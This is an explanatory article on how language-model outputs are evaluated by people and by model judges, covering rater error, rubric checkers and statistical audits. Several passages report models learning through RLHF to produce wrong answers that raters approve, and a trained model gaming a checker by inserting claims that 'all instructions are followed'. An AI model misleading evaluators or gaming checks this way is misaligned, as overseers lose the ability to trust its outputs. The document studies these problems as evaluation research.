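Long or technical answers take more time and skill to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters three minutes to check an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to check a program. They hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten students who knew Python. Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a passage and up to $9 for one on a program, and the study took 150 hours.

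Marking steps can take a lot of time and expertise. Hard2Verify's labels took more than 16 minutes per step, and ProcessBench's required advanced training in mathematics. Labelling takes less expertise when people only have to compare steps with supplied documents, as in GRACE.

Automatic grading is much cheaper than human grading. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) cites a course whose teachers spent 20 hours giving oral exams to 40 students. The paper's own 20-minute typed exam, which language models conduct and grade, cost about 25 cents per student.

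### Errors that raters miss

Hosking and colleagues first tested what an overall score captures. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts, most of them by language models, for ten types of error. Another group gave the same texts overall scores from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

A second experiment tested whether confident wording hides factual errors. The researchers told the model to answer either cautiously or with authority, but didn't show the raters this instruction. They then carefully checked 300 of the outputs themselves. The table shows the percentage of outputs with a factual error, excluding refusals.

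| Hidden instruction | According to crowdworkers (%) | According to the researchers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

Crowdworkers found errors in 2.2% of the confident answers, their lowest rate, while the researchers found errors in 24.6%, their highest. That gap is too large to be chance. Crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up, but at the rate they were paid they had little time to do so. The researchers' percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 outputs, 12 in 59 and 14 in 57, so the confident answers may not have contained more errors than the others.

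Wen and colleagues asked whether training on human ratings makes this problem worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to predict people's ratings and then train the language model to earn high predicted ratings. If raters tend to approve wrong answers that sound right, the language model may learn to write them.

The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models. One chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Raters then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong output, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

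| Task | Source of the reward | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions | Model of people's verdicts on such arguments | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Passage questions | Model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Training raised the share of outputs that raters approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct hardly rose. In one published case, the program written after training passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the program written before training. The three-minute limit probably mattered a lot for the passages. They averaged about 5,000 tokens, which few people can read in that time, so raters had to rely partly on the model's argument.

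Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in how the models were trained. The code cut each passage to under 500 tokens, which by GPT-4o's estimate left 86% to 88% of the examples without the information needed to answer. The reward model's input left out the passage entirely, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they reran one of the three set-ups with full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%.

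The critics did not repeat the human ratings. Their results weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but don't account for the raters' mistakes. Raters with little time accepted 30% to 47% of the wrong outputs even before the disputed training.

These models are now several generations old. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, but people still have trouble identifying the mistakes that remain. In the pilot of the 2026 physics study, when two people both found a false step in a newer model's solution, they usually named different steps.

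### What people notice that fixed rules don't

An automatic scoring program checks only the requirements its programmer thought to include. If a request is "Explain how vaccines work in under 50 words, without commas", a program that checks only the word limit and the commas will pass the reply "I can't help with that", even though it explains nothing. People are good at catching such replies. In Hosking and colleagues' study, raters agreed with each other more about refusals than about any other error.

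The same study included answers that a model had written for a different request. Raters scored these lower than the other answer in the pair over 97% of the time, whereas an automatic check of length or format could easily have passed them. However, raters also reported more factual errors in these answers, even though answering the wrong question does not make a statement false. A bad overall impression seems to have affected how they judged specific criteria.

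People also notice faults in the test itself. EngTrace's experts found faults in rewordings that had passed a program's checks. Chandna and colleagues noticed that their trained models almost always chose the same option, A or B, whatever the question, even though the automatic reward had kept rising during training. This led them to find the missing passages.

Challen and Zilles ran 619 automated checks on conversations between their exam system and simulated students, and the final version passed them all. After a class of 11 used the system, the researchers reviewed some of the transcripts by hand and had another model review all of them. These reviews showed that the grading was crediting students with ideas that had come from the interviewer. Because a model did some of the reviewing, the example supports open-ended review by models as well as by people.

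### How consistent people are

A judge's agreement with people means little without a figure for how well people agree with each other.

Agreement between human graders can be very low. Messer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, had 28 people grade Java programs from an introductory course, in groups of four who used the same rubric. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, averaged 0.2 for correctness and under 0.1 for readability, elegance and documentation. Statisticians recommend at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Graders were often inconsistent with themselves too. Alpha also tends to be low when the programs are similar in quality, which may partly explain the result.

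Low agreement among graders doesn't always change the outcome. Challen and Zilles cite a British clinical examination in which differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. The close match between the students and the model judge in Hua and colleagues' study suggests that short answers with a clear reference are easier to grade.

People's own opinions also vary. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared people's survey answers with those of nine language models. People gave the same answer to paraphrased questions about values about 85% of the time. Eight of the models did so 100% of the time, and the ninth, Llama 4 Scout, about 90%. The researchers count the models' greater consistency as a failure to imitate people, but it would be a success for someone who wants a model to give the same answer however a question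 is worded.

The 85% doesn't measure the effect of wording alone, because people also change their answers when the wording stays the same, just as models do between runs. When a personality survey repeated a question in identical words, people gave the same answer only about 73% of the time. The two figures come from different questionnaires, so they don't show that rewording makes people more consistent.

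### Experts write the criteria and a model applies them

Many evaluators combine human judgment with automatic grading. One way is to have people decide what a good response must contain and have a model check for it. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, built a benchmark of 1,645 requests in this way:

1. An expert writes a request, often as the last turn of a conversation, and keeps it only if a model fails to follow it fully.
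2. The same expert splits the request into as many as 20 yes-or-no criteria, which other people then review.
3. The model being tested responds.
4. OpenAI's o3-mini decides separately whether the response meets each criterion.
5. The response succeeds only if it meets all of them.

In one published example, the response has to list five to eight hikes in the Ozarks from shortest to longest, format each trail's name in a certain way, and replace two trails from the previous answer with different ones. A program would need special code to check all this, and the code would be useless for the next request. A model can instead check the response against any criterion that an expert can put into words.

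Models make mistakes when they check whether a response meets each criterion. Measured against human verdicts on each criterion, o3-mini had an F1 score of 0.723 and Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, had 0.515. Training on expert verdicts raised Llama's score to 0.728. These mistakes matter more when a response must meet every criterion to pass. If a checker had a 5% chance of wrongly failing each criterion that a response met, and its errors were independent, it would reject 30% of perfect responses to requests with seven criteria.

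Written criteria can also have gaps. When He and colleagues trained a model to satisfy the checker, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which caused the checker to pass them wrongly. The researchers solved this by adding two criteria to every request, one against such remarks and one against responses that break off early.

### People label only the disputed cases

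Another way to save human time is to have models grade everything and send people only the cases where the models disagree or are uncertain. GRACE's test set consists of such cases. *AURA* (2026) does this in rounds. It starts with a small set of comparisons that people have verified and estimates which of the judge's other verdicts people would agree with. It then picks informative ones for people to check and updates its estimates.

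Having people review only the outputs on which two model judges disagree can miss errors that both judges make. Suppose the judges agree on 9,000 of 10,000 outputs, and people settle the other 1,000. If both judges are wrong about 5% of the outputs they agree on, perhaps because both score long answers too highly, 450 errors go unnoticed. A random sample of 200 of the agreed cases would contain about 10 of these errors, enough to reveal the problem.

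The human labels also can't show how accurate the judges are overall, because disputed cases are harder than average. Estimating overall accuracy requires people to label randomly chosen outputs.

### Correcting a judge with a random audit

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine many automatic verdicts with a small number of human ones. Suppose an automatic judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. People then grade a random 400 of them and pass 71%, while the judge passed 79% of the same 400. The judge was 8 percentage points too lenient on those 400, so the corrected pass rate for all 10,000 is 80 − 8 = 72%.

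corrected rate = judge's rate on all outputs − (judge's rate on audited outputs − people's rate on audited outputs)

Let f be the judge's verdict and Y the human one, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For N outputs, of which people audit n, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

variance = σ²(f − Y) / n + σ²(f) / N

where σ² stands for the variance of the quantity in brackets. The 95% interval is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Strictly, the formula assumes that the audited outputs are separate from the N. Using the judge's rate on the other 9,600 outputs instead would change the result by less than a tenth of a point.

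The pass rates alone aren't enough to calculate σ²(f − Y), which depends on how often the judge and the people disagree in each direction. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for yes-or-no verdicts that amounts to

σ²(f − Y) = a + b − (a − b)²

where a is the share of audited outputs that only the judge passes and b is the share that only people pass. Suppose the judge alone passes 44 of the 400 and people alone pass 12. Then a = 0.11 and b = 0.03, so σ²(f − Y) is 0.14 − 0.0064 = 0.1336. The judge's own variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The total is 0.1336/400 + 0.16/10,000 = 0.00035, which gives a margin of 3.7 points. The true rate therefore probably lies between 68.3% and 75.7%.

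The table compares this result with other ways of using the same data.

| Method | Estimated pass rate (%) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only, 10,000 outputs | 80.0 | ±0.8 |
| People only, 400 outputs | 71.0 | ±4.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 72.0 | ±3.7 |
| The same with a weight on the judge | 71.7 | ±3.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 72.7 | ±5.4 |

The margin of error from the judge's scores alone is the smallest, but it is centered on the wrong pass rate because it doesn't account for the judge's leniency. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical testing, estimates how often the judge passes good outputs and how often it fails bad ones. It then calculates the true pass rate at which such a judge would pass 80% of outputs. Chen and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than this correction in large samples.

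The correction helps only if the judge's verdicts are informative. If the judge alone passed 72 of the audited outputs and people alone passed 40, the pass rates and the corrected rate would be the same as before, but the margin would grow to 5.2 points. That is worse than ignoring the judge. The weighted version avoids this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a number λ:

corrected rate = people's rate + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on audited outputs)

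Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method. The best λ is about 0.7 in the first example and 0.3 in the second, where it reduces the margin to 4.3 points.

### When the audit is worth doing

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels the weighted method is worth:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the first example ρ² is about 0.42, so the 400 labels are equivalent to about 665. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. Even an acceptable judge can add little. With 30 human labels, 300 judge scores and a ρ² of 0.4, the judge adds the equivalent of only 17 labels.

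The correction is still needed when agreement is high. Arawjo had six model judges score 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. The average judge score agreed fairly well with human scores, with a weighted kappa of 0.66 on a sample of 30 essays per topic. The judges' scores showed a clear difference in quality between topics (p = 0.0002), but trained raters' scores for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated another by 0.06. Biases that small hardly affect agreement, but over hundreds of essays they make the topics appear to differ in quality.

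After the correction, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the audit with 300 different random samples, and the corrected test found a difference in 5% of them, which is the expected rate of false alarms. In simulations with yes-or-no verdicts and no correction, even a judge with a kappa of 0.81 led to false findings about 37% of the time.

For the audit, people must label a separate random sample of outputs from each system or group under comparison, with at least 30 labels in each. Nobody should use those labels to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then do better on the audited outputs than on the rest, and the correction would be too small.

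The method also assumes that the human verdicts are correct. If the raters in the first example had overlooked errors in 20 of the 284 outputs they passed, the pass rate in the audit should have been 66% and the corrected rate 67%, which is outside the interval from 68.3% to 75.7%. More labels from the same raters would narrow the interval without moving it closer to 67%, so it may be better to spend the money on more time or expertise for each label.
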